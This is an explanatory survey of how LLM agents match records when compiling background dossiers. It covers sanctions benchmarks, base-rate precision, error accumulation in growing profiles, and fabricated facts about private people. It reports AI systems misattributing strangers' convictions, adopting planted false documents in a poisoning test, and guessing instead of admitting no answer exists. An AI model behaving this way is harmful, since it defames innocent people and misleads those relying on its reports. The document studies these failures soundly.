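*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of matching on sanctions data. It contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, each labeled by whether the two records describe the same person, company or other entity. Analysts at OpenSanctions judged 501,298 of the pairs. Software added the other 254,242, because when an analyst merges two records of a politician, the records of the offices the politician held merge as well. These added pairs are all matches, so every method scores somewhat higher than it would on the analysts' pairs alone.

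The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The rule that OpenSanctions had used in production scored 91.3%, and the best language models scored 98% to 99%. The gap is larger than it looks because 77% of the pairs are matches, so a program that always answered "same" would score 87%. The two right-hand columns below, calculated from the error counts that Smith and colleagues publish, show false matches and missed matches separately, which F1 combines.

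| Method | F1 | Non-matching pairs accepted | Matching pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions rule | 91.3% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 95.2% | 29% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had almost the same F1, but GPT-5 Nano accepted about eleven times as many non-matching pairs. A buyer who compared them on F1 alone could not tell which was more likely to attach a stranger's conviction to a job applicant.

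Smith and colleagues attribute the models' errors mainly to missing matches when one record is in Latin script and the other in Cyrillic or Arabic, and to rejecting true matches over small discrepancies, such as a date that is off by one day. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.5, which missed ten times as many matches as it falsely made. It fits GPT-4o less well, which made slightly more false matches than missed ones, and it doesn't fit GPT-5 Nano at all.

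The rule's errors are almost all false matches, partly by design. OpenSanctions set a very low match threshold, 0.15, so that analysts would see every possible match and throw out the wrong ones. A higher threshold would have lowered the 62%, but the rule would still have matched pairs like the two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers, different national identity numbers and addresses in different cities, yet the rule scored them at 0.98.

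A person can see at once that the national identity numbers conflict, and a better rule could detect it too. The Fellegi-Sunter method, for example, would give that disagreement a large negative weight and reject the match. Some of the models' advantage on this benchmark therefore comes from the weakness of the rule they replaced.

Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, matched Italian academics to their profiles in the publication database Scopus, using 606 deliberately hard cases. For instance, two men named Davide Rossi are both associate professors at the University of Bologna, one in computer science and the other in electronics. Given the titles and keywords of each profile's papers, the open model Llama 3.1 70B reached 97.7% precision and 89.8% recall. A method with no language model counted how many of the works cited in a profile also appeared in the reference lists of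 academics in the right field. For the electronics professor, the overlap was 92% with his own profile and 6% with his namesake's. This method reached 96.6% precision and 92.9% recall in under two seconds, while the model took about an hour and a half.

Tuccari and colleagues got the best F1, 96.7%, by combining the two methods and sending the model only the cases in which the citations were inconclusive. The combination raised recall to 97.2%, but it also accepted about 15 of the 212 wrong profiles, compared with about 8 for the model alone. The higher recall is worth the extra errors in a bibliographic database, but it may not be in a report on a job applicant, where each extra error would put someone else's history in the file.

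Language models add little when records are clean. Dasanaike matched North Carolina voters who had changed address to a file of a million voters, using only name and year of birth. The statistical programs Splink and fastLink and a new program built on pretrained language models all linked nearly every voter correctly. The new program did better than the other two when first and last names had swapped fields, when organisations' names were abbreviated, or when names were in different scripts. Language models should therefore help most with messy text such as news stories and web pages, which make up most of what AI agents read.

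### Screening names and searching the news

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two US Federal Reserve staff members, measured false alarms when language models match organisation names and addresses. The study took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US Treasury's sanctions lists and paired each with an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a close variant that should count as a match, and a close variant that should not. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the true variant was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the false one was "Mellot Insurance Corp." GPT-4o wrote the close variants and the researchers reviewed them. Eight language models from four developers and several standard programs for comparing spellings then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

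Averaged over match thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best spelling program and found 11% more of the true matches. The four smaller models cut false positives by 80%. The baseline was strong because Allen and Hatfield had first cleaned up the text, for example by turning every "ltd" into "limited".

We can infer little about namesakes from those gains, because the test left out people's names. The researchers excluded them because the sanctions lists contain many names transliterated from other scripts, and Smith and colleagues found that models miss matches among such names. A harder problem is that the study measures how well a program tells similar strings apart, and comparing names cannot separate the burglar from the caretaker when both are called Michael Turner.

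Language models were more than ten thousand times slower than the programs that compare spelling, so Allen and Hatfield built a cascade that accepts exact matches, settles other clear cases by spelling, and calls a model only for the rest. On organisations and addresses, it took 45% less time with no loss of accuracy. If a firm used it for people, it would accept every exact namesake without using a model to check the context, adding false matches.

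The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold made hardly any difference. That is convenient for a bank, but it leaves few borderline pairs for a clerk to review. The study did not test whether the extreme scores were calibrated, which matters more when matching people than when matching street addresses.

The screening agent that Chernakov and colleagues built comes closer to compiling a dossier. They ran it with three models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini. They tested it on the computer scientists, who stood in for people with nothing to hide, on the people under US sanctions, and on two groups in between. Those two groups, politicians and people on regulators' watchlists, were taken from OpenSanctions.

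| Group | Average risk score, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 to 0.029 |
| Politicians and other public officials | 0.063 to 0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167 to 0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730 to 0.863 |

The scores rise in the expected order, and Chernakov and colleagues interpret the middle groups' scores as appropriately graduated risk. Everyone in the watchlist group has had a warning, fine, ban or similar action from a regulator, and many are probably much less famous than a sanctioned oligarch. The group may have scored 0.17 because the models rated a fine as less serious than sanctions, because the search missed the record, or because pages about other people diluted it. The program averages its page scores, so one page about a man's fine, scored 0.9, and nine pages about his namesakes, each scored 0, would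 average 0.09. The model that writes the verdict also receives the individual page scores and might correct for this. Readers cannot tell from the published averages which explanation is right, because nobody checked which pages were about the right person.

### From benchmark to dossier

Precision falls as a search takes in more strangers, as it did when the search for Michael Turner widened from one state to the whole country, and benchmarks contain relatively few strangers. If *p* is the share of candidate records that belong to the subject, *R* is recall and *F* is the false match rate, then

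precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a matcher has 99% recall and a 1% false match rate, lower than that of any model in the OpenSanctions table. An agent compiling dossiers uses it to check 5,000 candidate records, 100 of which belong to the person they are being matched to. The matcher accepts 99 of those 100 records and 49 of the 4,900 that belong to other people. The finished dossiers hold 148 records, and 49 of them, about a third, are someone else's.

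The same matcher would have a precision of 99.7% on the OpenSanctions mix of pairs, where matches outnumber non-matches by more than three to one. The next table applies the formula to the error rates that Smith and colleagues measured.

| Matcher | Precision on the benchmark's mix | If 1 candidate in 10 is the subject's | If 1 in 50 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example (99% recall, 1% false matches) | 99.7% | 92% | 67% |
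| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92% | 27% | 6% |
| OpenSanctions rule | 84% | 15% | 3% |

When most candidate records belong to other people, Claude Opus 4.5 has higher precision than GPT-4o, although its F1 on the benchmark was more than three points lower. It misses a few more genuine records, which lowers precision only a little, but its slightly lower false match rate raises precision a great deal.

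These figures apply only roughly to dossiers. The benchmark contains look-alike pairs, because OpenSanctions' software had already discarded records with nothing in common. A web search also returns pages that any model would reject, such as one about a racehorse called Michael Turner, so the false match rate across all search results should be lower than in the table. But the share of results about a private person with a common name may be well below 1 in 50.

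Even before language models took over the task, researchers had found that benchmarks can overstate how accurately systems match records. *Bridging the Gap between Reality and Ideality of Entity Matching* (2022) argues that 100 wrong candidates for each right one is a realistic ratio, because the blocking step keeps many candidates to avoid losing the right one. At that ratio, the scores of leading systems fell sharply, to an F1 of 14.5% on one test. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) reports that the matching software at PatentsView, a database that links American patents to their inventors, had nearly perfect precision and recall on benchmarks, but the data science team saw lower accuracy in use. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) adds that a ranking of programs by F1 on benchmark data may not hold for the full population.

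An operator can regain precision by accepting only the strongest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect with a longer version of the formula, which also counts cases where the system picks the wrong person even though the right one is among the candidates. If only 1 in 10,000 of the people they searched for had a match, their method could keep precision at 90% but would find only about 9% of the existing matches. A dossier compiled this strictly would omit most of the information an employer is paying for.

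The errors will probably cluster on a few people, as they did in the background checks Lageson and Stewart studied. If a model mistakes the burglar for the caretaker on one page, it will probably make the same mistake on other pages about that burglary, even before the growing profile starts to influence later decisions.

### Private people and famous namesakes

Context helps a model match records only if the records contain it. Records of sanctioned people contain more than most, because governments publish aliases, dates of birth and passport numbers to help banks recognise these people. Even so, half the entries in OpenSanctions Pairs have five or fewer fields filled in. A private person may appear on the web only in a race result or a parish newsletter, and a court index may give little more than a name.

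The instructions that work well on the benchmark are risky for such thin records. Smith and colleagues' standard prompt tells the model to look for conflicts, states that "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference", and makes "same" the default answer. These instructions suit the benchmark because 77% of its pairs are matches. That share corresponds to a starting match weight of about +1.7, whereas the burglary record and the caretaker started at −23.25. A news story that reports only that Michael Turner burgled a house does not contradict anything the school knows about its applicant, so a model that followed the prompt would attach the story to him.

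Famous namesakes make the task harder. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage with one name marked and up to 16 possible Wikipedia entries, and let them choose one or answer that none fitted. When a simple keyword search supplied the candidates, GPT-5.4-mini scored 98% on distinctive names. On ambiguous names, it scored 87% when the correct entry was the most popular one for that name and 75% when it was a less popular one.

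Part of that gap came from the search, which left the right entry off the list more often when a more popular one existed. The model's tendency to pick famous entries also contributed. In several passages about football, the list included the right entry, the England football team, but the model chose the country England. Newer and larger models may do better, but every entry in the test has a Wikipedia page, so even the obscure ones are better documented than a private individual such as a school caretaker.

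A search for a private person will most likely return only other people. Polat and colleagues tested models on lists that lacked the right answer. Across three search methods, six models correctly answered "none" in 8% to 56% of these cases. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 29% to 45%, which means it usually chose a wrong entry. Dasanaike found a milder version of the same weakness after removing the true match for one voter in five. When the programs had to set their own thresholds without labelled examples, Splink and fastLink did better than the program built on language models.

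The chance of a dossier containing no strangers' records therefore depends heavily on how many strangers the agent reads about. If it opens 50 pages about other Michael Turners and none about the caretaker, a 1% false match rate gives a 39% chance of attaching at least one of those pages to him, assuming the errors are independent. If errors cluster, that chance would be lower, but more pages would be attached to him when errors did occur. None of the studies above tested a large group of people in his position.

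### Lower rates and larger counts

Even if language models reduce false matches in real dossiers, more people could end up with a wrong dossier if customers order many more of them. Suppose conventional firms produce 1 million dossiers a year and 4% contain somebody else's record, which makes 40,000 wrong dossiers. If agents cut that rate to 1% but are so cheap that customers order 10 million, the number of wrong dossiers rises to 100,000.

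A fourfold reduction in the error rate lowers the total number of errors only if orders grow less than fourfold. If the 92% reduction in Allen and Hatfield's study carried over to people, which nobody has shown, orders could grow 12.5-fold before the total rose. The calculation also assumes that an agent examines as many strangers' records per dossier as a conventional firm does. An agent that searched the web as well as the usual databases might examine twice as many, which would raise the 2.5 to 5.

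The tenfold growth is only an assumption, but investigations have become much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their agent investigated, and estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a person hours. At that price, people who would never have hired an investigator can afford to look up a lodger or a volunteer.

The extra errors would fall mostly on people who would not otherwise have been checked. If 1 million of the 10 million dossiers replaced conventional checks, 10,000 of those would be wrong, compared with 40,000 of the checks they replaced. The other 90,000 wrong dossiers would come from checks that nobody would have ordered at the old price.

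## How one wrong match leads to others

An agent that compiles a dossier compares each new record with its profile of the subject, which consists of the records it has already accepted. Each acceptance therefore changes the next comparison, whereas the calculations so far have treated each record as a separate decision with a fixed chance of error. Errors accumulate when the contents or size of the profile make further false matches more likely.

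False matches accumulate when an agent accepts later records that it would have rejected if it had not accepted the first. A single false match might put one burglary on the caretaker's report. With accumulation, the agent also adds a town and an accomplice's name from the story about that burglary to the profile, then accepts a court listing because it comes from the same town. Several false matches in one report do not prove accumulation, since a model may misread five stories about the burglar for the same reason, regardless of their order.

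Conventional software has a similar problem. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a guide by engineers at Walmart, gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, with different telephone numbers and addresses. A third record contains only the name, so nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant and it matches both. Many systems assume that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so they merge the two restaurants without comparing them. On a benchmark of 5 million records, this chaining cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. A newspaper item that gives only the name Michael Turner could link the caretaker to the burglar in the same way.

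Pavani and colleagues fixed this by comparing records from both groups directly before merging them, which brought F1 back to 0.667. On a music database, where the matcher was often wrong, the same check recovered only part of the loss. A language model that receives the whole profile can make these comparisons in one step, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

### Sixteen records instead of one

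In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the size of a profile affects a language model's decisions. They used records of companies that had won French public contracts, in which one company can appear under several spellings and at several branches. Most records carry a government registry number whose first nine digits identify the legal company. They hid these numbers from the models and used them to check the answers.

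The experiment used the 266 companies with at least 17 records each. Sixteen of a company's records, picked at random, formed its profile. The new records to compare with the profile were a seventeenth from the same company and two from other companies with similar names. The model received the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 records of the profile, which the prompt described as verified, and one new record giving a name, town and postcode. It had to answer yes or no: did the new record belong to the same company? The new record stayed the same while the profile grew, so any change in the answer came from the profile.

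| Model | False match rate, 1 record shown | False match rate, 16 shown | Recall, 1 shown | Recall, 16 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

The false match rate on these lookalikes rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, by 24.0 points in Claude Sonnet 5, and by 22.0 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. Prompt length did not explain the rise, since repeating one record 16 times lowered the false match rate in five of the six open models. The order of the records did not explain it either, since reversing it changed the rate by less than a point.

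Recall rose too, so the models might have become better at the task. To check, Han and colleagues calculated the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen lookalike. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The open models' AUC was between 0.70 and 0.72 with one record shown and between 0.75 and 0.80 with 16, a gain of only 0.05 to 0.08.

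As a profile grows, a new record needs less evidence to be accepted as a match. The open models' match threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, but their scores rose for true matches and lookalikes alike. Lowering an exam's pass mark from 70 to 50 has a similar effect, because more good and bad candidates pass although the exam is no better at telling them apart.

Han and colleagues suggest that each added record brings details that a stranger might share, such as a town or a word in the name, while the details that set the stranger apart stay the same. Under Fellegi-Sunter weights, if 1 stranger in 500 lives in any given town, agreement with a profile that lists one town adds about 9 points. If the profile lists 16 such towns, about 1 stranger in 31 will match one of them by chance, so agreement adds only about 5. A model that adds 9 points in both cases overstates the odds of a match 16-fold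 for the profile with 16 towns.

Three models also accepted lookalikes that they would have rejected if they had compared them with each record in the profile separately. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 36.8% of lookalikes when it read all 16 records together, but matched only 23.1% to at least one record when it judged the records separately. The share of lookalikes to which it gave a match probability above 99% rose from 0.9% with one record to 31.6% with 16. An agent that reports such probabilities could therefore express the most confidence about the people on whom it has collected the most records.

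### After a false merge

Han and colleagues next put an error into the profile on purpose. One version held four verified records, and the other replaced one of them with a record from a lookalike company. Qwen2.5-32B then accepted a second record from the lookalike company in 30.8% of cases with the clean profile and 55.1% with the contaminated one. Both profiles had four records, so the rise came from the swap.

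Acceptance increased in all six open models. It also rose from 7.5% to 14.2% in Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 13.2% to 24.5% in Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on. Without reasoning, Sonnet 5 went from 11.3% to 17.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The models may have been reasoning correctly. The prompt described every record in the profile as verified, including the one from the wrong person, so a second record from that person did match a verified record. A perfect matcher that accepted this premise would add all of that person's records to the profile. More accurate models may therefore make fewer first mistakes but add more wrong records after each one.

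### Remedies

Telling models to look for evidence of a different company before answering helped Qwen2.5-14B but raised the false match rate of two other models. Showing models only the last four records of the profile barely helped, because four records already produced most of the shift. With four records, Qwen2.5-32B still had a false match rate of 29.9%, compared with 36.8% with the full profile.

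Han and colleagues also tried checking profiles as they grew, by comparing each member with the first record again and removing any that the model now rejected. This raised model calls per record from 2.37 to 3.00 and left F1 unchanged. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that asks a model to sort a whole set of records into groups. With this method, models made the opposite error, leaving out true matches more often as the set grew.

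The remedy that worked was a higher threshold, chosen with labelled data. The researchers fed the open models 2,572 records from 404 companies with confusable names, one at a time. They used the correct answers for part of the data to choose the threshold that found the most true matches while keeping precision at least as high as when the model compared each new record only with the first one in the profile. On the rest of the data, five of the six models found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches with this threshold as with the one-record method, with no detectable loss of precision. One threshold for all profile sizes did as well as a separate one for each size.

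This worked because the larger profiles had raised most scores without making the ranking worse, so a stricter threshold could undo much of the shift. Labelled examples were needed to set that threshold. But in larger profiles, 83% of Qwen2.5-32B's wrong decisions had a probability of at least 0.9999, which leaves almost no room for a threshold to separate them from right ones. The calibration records also came from the same source as the test records. A firm that compiles dossiers would need labelled records of people like its subjects and access to the model's probabilities, which Han and colleagues could not get for the Claude models.

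### Common names and unique identifiers

All of these records describe companies. The 266 companies were unusually well documented and were tested against names chosen to be similar. The size of the effect in dossiers on people is unknown.

The shift also disappeared in a second dataset of Czech and Bulgarian contract notices, where each record gave a street address, postcode and town. One record was usually enough to identify the company. From a single record, the models found 77% to 99% of true matches, compared with 3% to 42% for the French records, and their false match rates did not rise significantly as the profile grew. However, adding street addresses to the French records did not remove the shift. One likely reason is that a French company's branches have different addresses. The same difficulty arises with people who have moved often.

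The caretaker is closer to the French case. His name is common and there is little about him online, so his profile would be built on weak evidence. Suppose the school also orders a report on a nurse whose licence number appears on most of her records. She is closer to the Czech and Bulgarian case, but contamination can still affect her. In that dataset, the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B accepted the intruder's other records rose from 2.4% to 67.5% after one false merge.

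The table below applies Qwen2.5-32B's rates to a namesake with ten records, which the agent encounters one at a time. It assumes that the rates for companies also hold for people and that the rate changes only once, after the first false match.

| | Caretaker (French rates) | Nurse (Czech and Bulgarian rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting each record before any false match | 30.8% | 2.4% |
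| Chance afterwards | 55.1% | 67.5% |
| Chance that at least one record gets in | 97% | 22% |
| Average number accepted | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Average if errors did not accumulate | 3.1 | 0.24 |

The caretaker is much worse off, but accumulation increases the nurse's risk by a larger proportion. Most subjects like her would have a report with none of the stranger's records, while 22% would have about four each. A fixed rule could prevent many of these errors. Pavani and colleagues reject any pair of records that both give an identifier, such as a telephone number, but clearly disagree on it. A licence number would suit this rule well, though it can't help with a news story that doesn't give one.

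Academic databases offer some evidence about people. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) reports that in 2011 the world's most prolific author appeared to be "Y. Wang", with 11 papers a day, because the data had merged hundreds of people into one. *Web-Scale Academic Name Disambiguation* (2023) treats removing wrongly assigned papers as a separate task because accumulated errors harm later assignments. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models confidently judged Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim to be one person, giving more weight to their shared co-authors than to their different given names.

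### When an error steers the search

An agent's early conclusions can also affect which records it finds. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional people and organisations, with a small set of documents to search. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, and its searches returned documents supporting the right answer 55.5 points less often. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. In other runs, the agents stated their own first guess, right or wrong, before searching. These guesses had smaller and less consistent effects, though they are closer to a growing profile than a user's suggestion is.

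One false document can mislead a finished report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called MisKnow-Agent, which writes credible documents supporting conclusions that the researchers have confirmed to be false. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models, and set 100 report-writing tasks. Without a false document, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. Using two to five documents raised the figure only to between 58% and 61%. Five models with search tools had already classified every document as false when they checked it on its own, so the agents' failure was not simply an inability to recognise a false claim.

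Early errors do not always seem to grow. When the false document appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report. Zhu and colleagues think later research can challenge or displace early errors. In a search for a private person with a common name, however, later results may mostly concern the same famous namesake and so reinforce the mistake.

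The researchers also told one of the agents to treat claims as unverified until reliable sources supported them. This reduced adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The same instruction would help the caretaker less, because the burglary really happened and court files and other newspapers would confirm it. The agent would need to check whether the burglar and the applicant are the same man.

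### Whether more records expose the mistake

A larger profile also gives an agent more chances to notice a contradiction, such as two different ages. The small rise in AUC that Han and colleagues measured supports this, and some experiments show a much larger benefit when the model is given all the evidence.

In the benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 81 of 100 questions correctly by piecing together records such as delivery logs and certificates. After the researchers added one false summary, it answered 12 correctly. In all 100 of these runs, the agent also retrieved at least one true record, but it searched less than before and usually accepted the summary. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5.4 the false summary and all the relevant records at once, it answered 91 correctly. An agent may therefore do better if it rereads the original records together before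 writing, instead of relying on decisions it made one at a time. This helps only if the records contain something that contradicts the error. The records in *DRNOISE* always did, but the French company records gave little beyond a name and a place.

Agents also miss contradictions in documents they have read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in sets of legal documents. Single agents read both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. When a lead agent had to delegate the reading to several workers, they found both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final report flagged the conflict in only 13.2%. The drop was largest when different workers read the two figures, because their summaries often left one out. In the same way, a dossier agent that gives court files to one worker and news stories to another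 could miss that they report different ages for the person.

Results from academic databases are modestly encouraging. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation*, asked models to find papers wrongly attached to scholars with the same name. On one dataset, GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.62, which rose to 0.66 when it first removed papers that did not fit the rest of the profile. A smaller model trained for the task, which also compared profiles from two databases, reached 0.82. Scholars' profiles contain titles, co-authors and research fields, so they offer more evidence of a wrong match than most private people's records do.

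In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 38.5% of them, the agent never noticed its first mistake, and steps were about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Software agents often recovered because feedback from the programs they were working on exposed the problem, but an agent compiling a dossier gets no error message when it adds a stranger's conviction to the subject's file.

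Even if someone finds the mistake, correcting the finished report may not be enough. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of language models with long-term memory, repairing the corrupted memory was more effective at stopping errors from spreading than correcting the affected answers. If an operator deletes the burglary from the caretaker's report but leaves it in the agent's stored profile, it may appear in the next report too.

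## Records that do not exist

A fabricated record corresponds to no real record about anyone, whereas a false match attributes a real record to the wrong person, as when a Google AI summary confused the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with a sex offender. Anyone who looks for the court file behind a fabricated conviction can expose the error, because no file exists. If the conviction is real but belongs to someone else, finding the file seems to confirm the false claim.

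Many wrong sentences mix true and false parts, so each sentence must be split into separate statements before anyone can classify it. If no record supports a statement about the subject, the next question is whether a record supports the same statement about someone else. The table applies this test to sentences that might appear in the caretaker's dossier.

| Statement in the dossier | What the records contain | Error |
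|---|---|---|
| A court convicted him of burglary in 2014 | The other Michael Turner's conviction | Misattribution |
| A court convicted him of theft in 2019 | His arrest for theft in 2019 and his release without charge | Fabricated conviction, real arrest |
| His date of birth is 3 May 1985 | A news story about him that gives no date of birth | Fabricated detail, real source |
| He left his last job because of a theft | His departure and the theft, in separate sources that do not connect them | Fabricated link, real facts |

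In the second row, the arrest belongs to the right man, but the conviction is fabricated, because no court recorded one for him or anyone else. This is so even though a clerk at a conventional firm could make the same mistake by entering the wrong code. The firm should restore the true outcome instead of reporting that he was never arrested. The invented link in the last row is harder to notice, because a reader who checks the departure and the theft separately will find both.

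Some statements are too vague to classify. If the dossier mentions only "a burglary conviction", with no court or year, the agent may have taken it from another person's file or made it up. Only a log of the pages the agent opened could show which happened.

### Why models invent facts about private people

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Unless it was given the date, any answer is a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

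"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented facts to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements would therefore concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that imitates the text well will also state birthdays for such people about 20% of the time, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nearly 20% of its birthday statements will be wrong, even if every birthday in the training text was correct.

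The exact result is a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that appear once, *N* is the number of examples, and *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, the limit is 18.9% minus *δ*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this limit, which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

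Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday because many texts repeat it, whereas a caretaker may have only one line in a school newsletter. The number of people who appear just once in the training data indicates how many others do not appear at all, and most private people probably belong to one of these two groups. The people who appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

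Kalai and colleagues stress that fabrication is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to all others would never fabricate anything. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that guesses on 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays will average 2.7 points, while a model that admits ignorance will get none.

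They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing those 1,000 birthdays would score about −9,000. A model then gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. That threshold would still be too low for a dossier, because a model that was 92% sure of each conviction it reported would get about 8 in every 100 wrong. A threshold of 99% would raise the penalty to 99 points.

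Searching the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search can find nothing. A request to list the caretaker's convictions, for example, has no correct answer. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions of this kind in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* They altered 25 solvable questions so that no answer fitted, and counted an agent as right if it reported this in either of two attempts. Gemini's research agent never did. Grok's did for 8% of the questions, OpenAI's for 28% and Perplexity's for 32%. Qwen's and Salesforce's agents scored 72% and 80%, but they got none of the 25 answerable questions right, so they were probably giving up on hard questions. The answerable questions were very difficult, and no agent got more than 28% of them right.

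### Test results on questions about people

OpenAI has published error rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts on people. Without web access, its model o1 answered 16% of the questions wrong. The later models o3 and o4-mini did worse, at 33% and 48%, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. With browsing, o3's rate fell to 2.4%, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). ChatGPT agent, which browses and carries out tasks for the user, answered 4.3% wrong.

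Even with browsing, the models rarely declined to answer. o3 got 96.6% of the questions right and 2.4% wrong, and left only 1% unanswered. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 70% instead of declining. For ChatGPT agent, the figure was about 75%.

Writing a biography is similar to writing a dossier, and the FActScore benchmark checks the individual claims in written biographies. A chart OpenAI published for GPT-5 shows an error rate of about 1% on FActScore for the reasoning version with browsing. At that rate, if errors were independent, a dossier of 30 claims would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim.

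These results are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one hallucination test, on cases that users had flagged, and no separate test on people. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has the same single heading for hallucinations. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

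PersonQA also covers only publicly available facts, the kind a search helps with most. Browsing makes the model less likely to invent facts, but a search for a private person may mostly return other people's records, which the model could attribute to the subject. A fourteenfold drop in wrong answers on PersonQA therefore does not imply a similar drop in wrong dossiers.

Testing models on private people is difficult because the tester needs to know the facts about them. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, solved this by questioning 29 models about his own life. He also used language models as judges, and the best judge detected known errors with an F1 of 0.93. A test on one person cannot give an error rate for people in general, but anyone could use the same method to check what models write about them.

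### Where inventions enter an agent's report

Research agents usually divide the work among several components. A search step condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such open-source agents on 20 general research tasks, none of them about individuals. The study compared sampled sentences with the material given to the component that wrote them. A sentence counted as a mistake if that material did not fully support it, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

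| Agent and component | Text it produces | Share with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent, search step | Summary of one page | 0.9% |
| AI-Q, search step | Extract from one page | 3.8% |
| TrajectoryKit, search step | Summary of one page | 14.9% |
| AI-Q, search step | Answer drawn from up to three pages | 62.0% |
| AI-Q, researcher | Notes on the search results | 70.8% |
| AI-Q, orchestrator | Final report | 30.9% |

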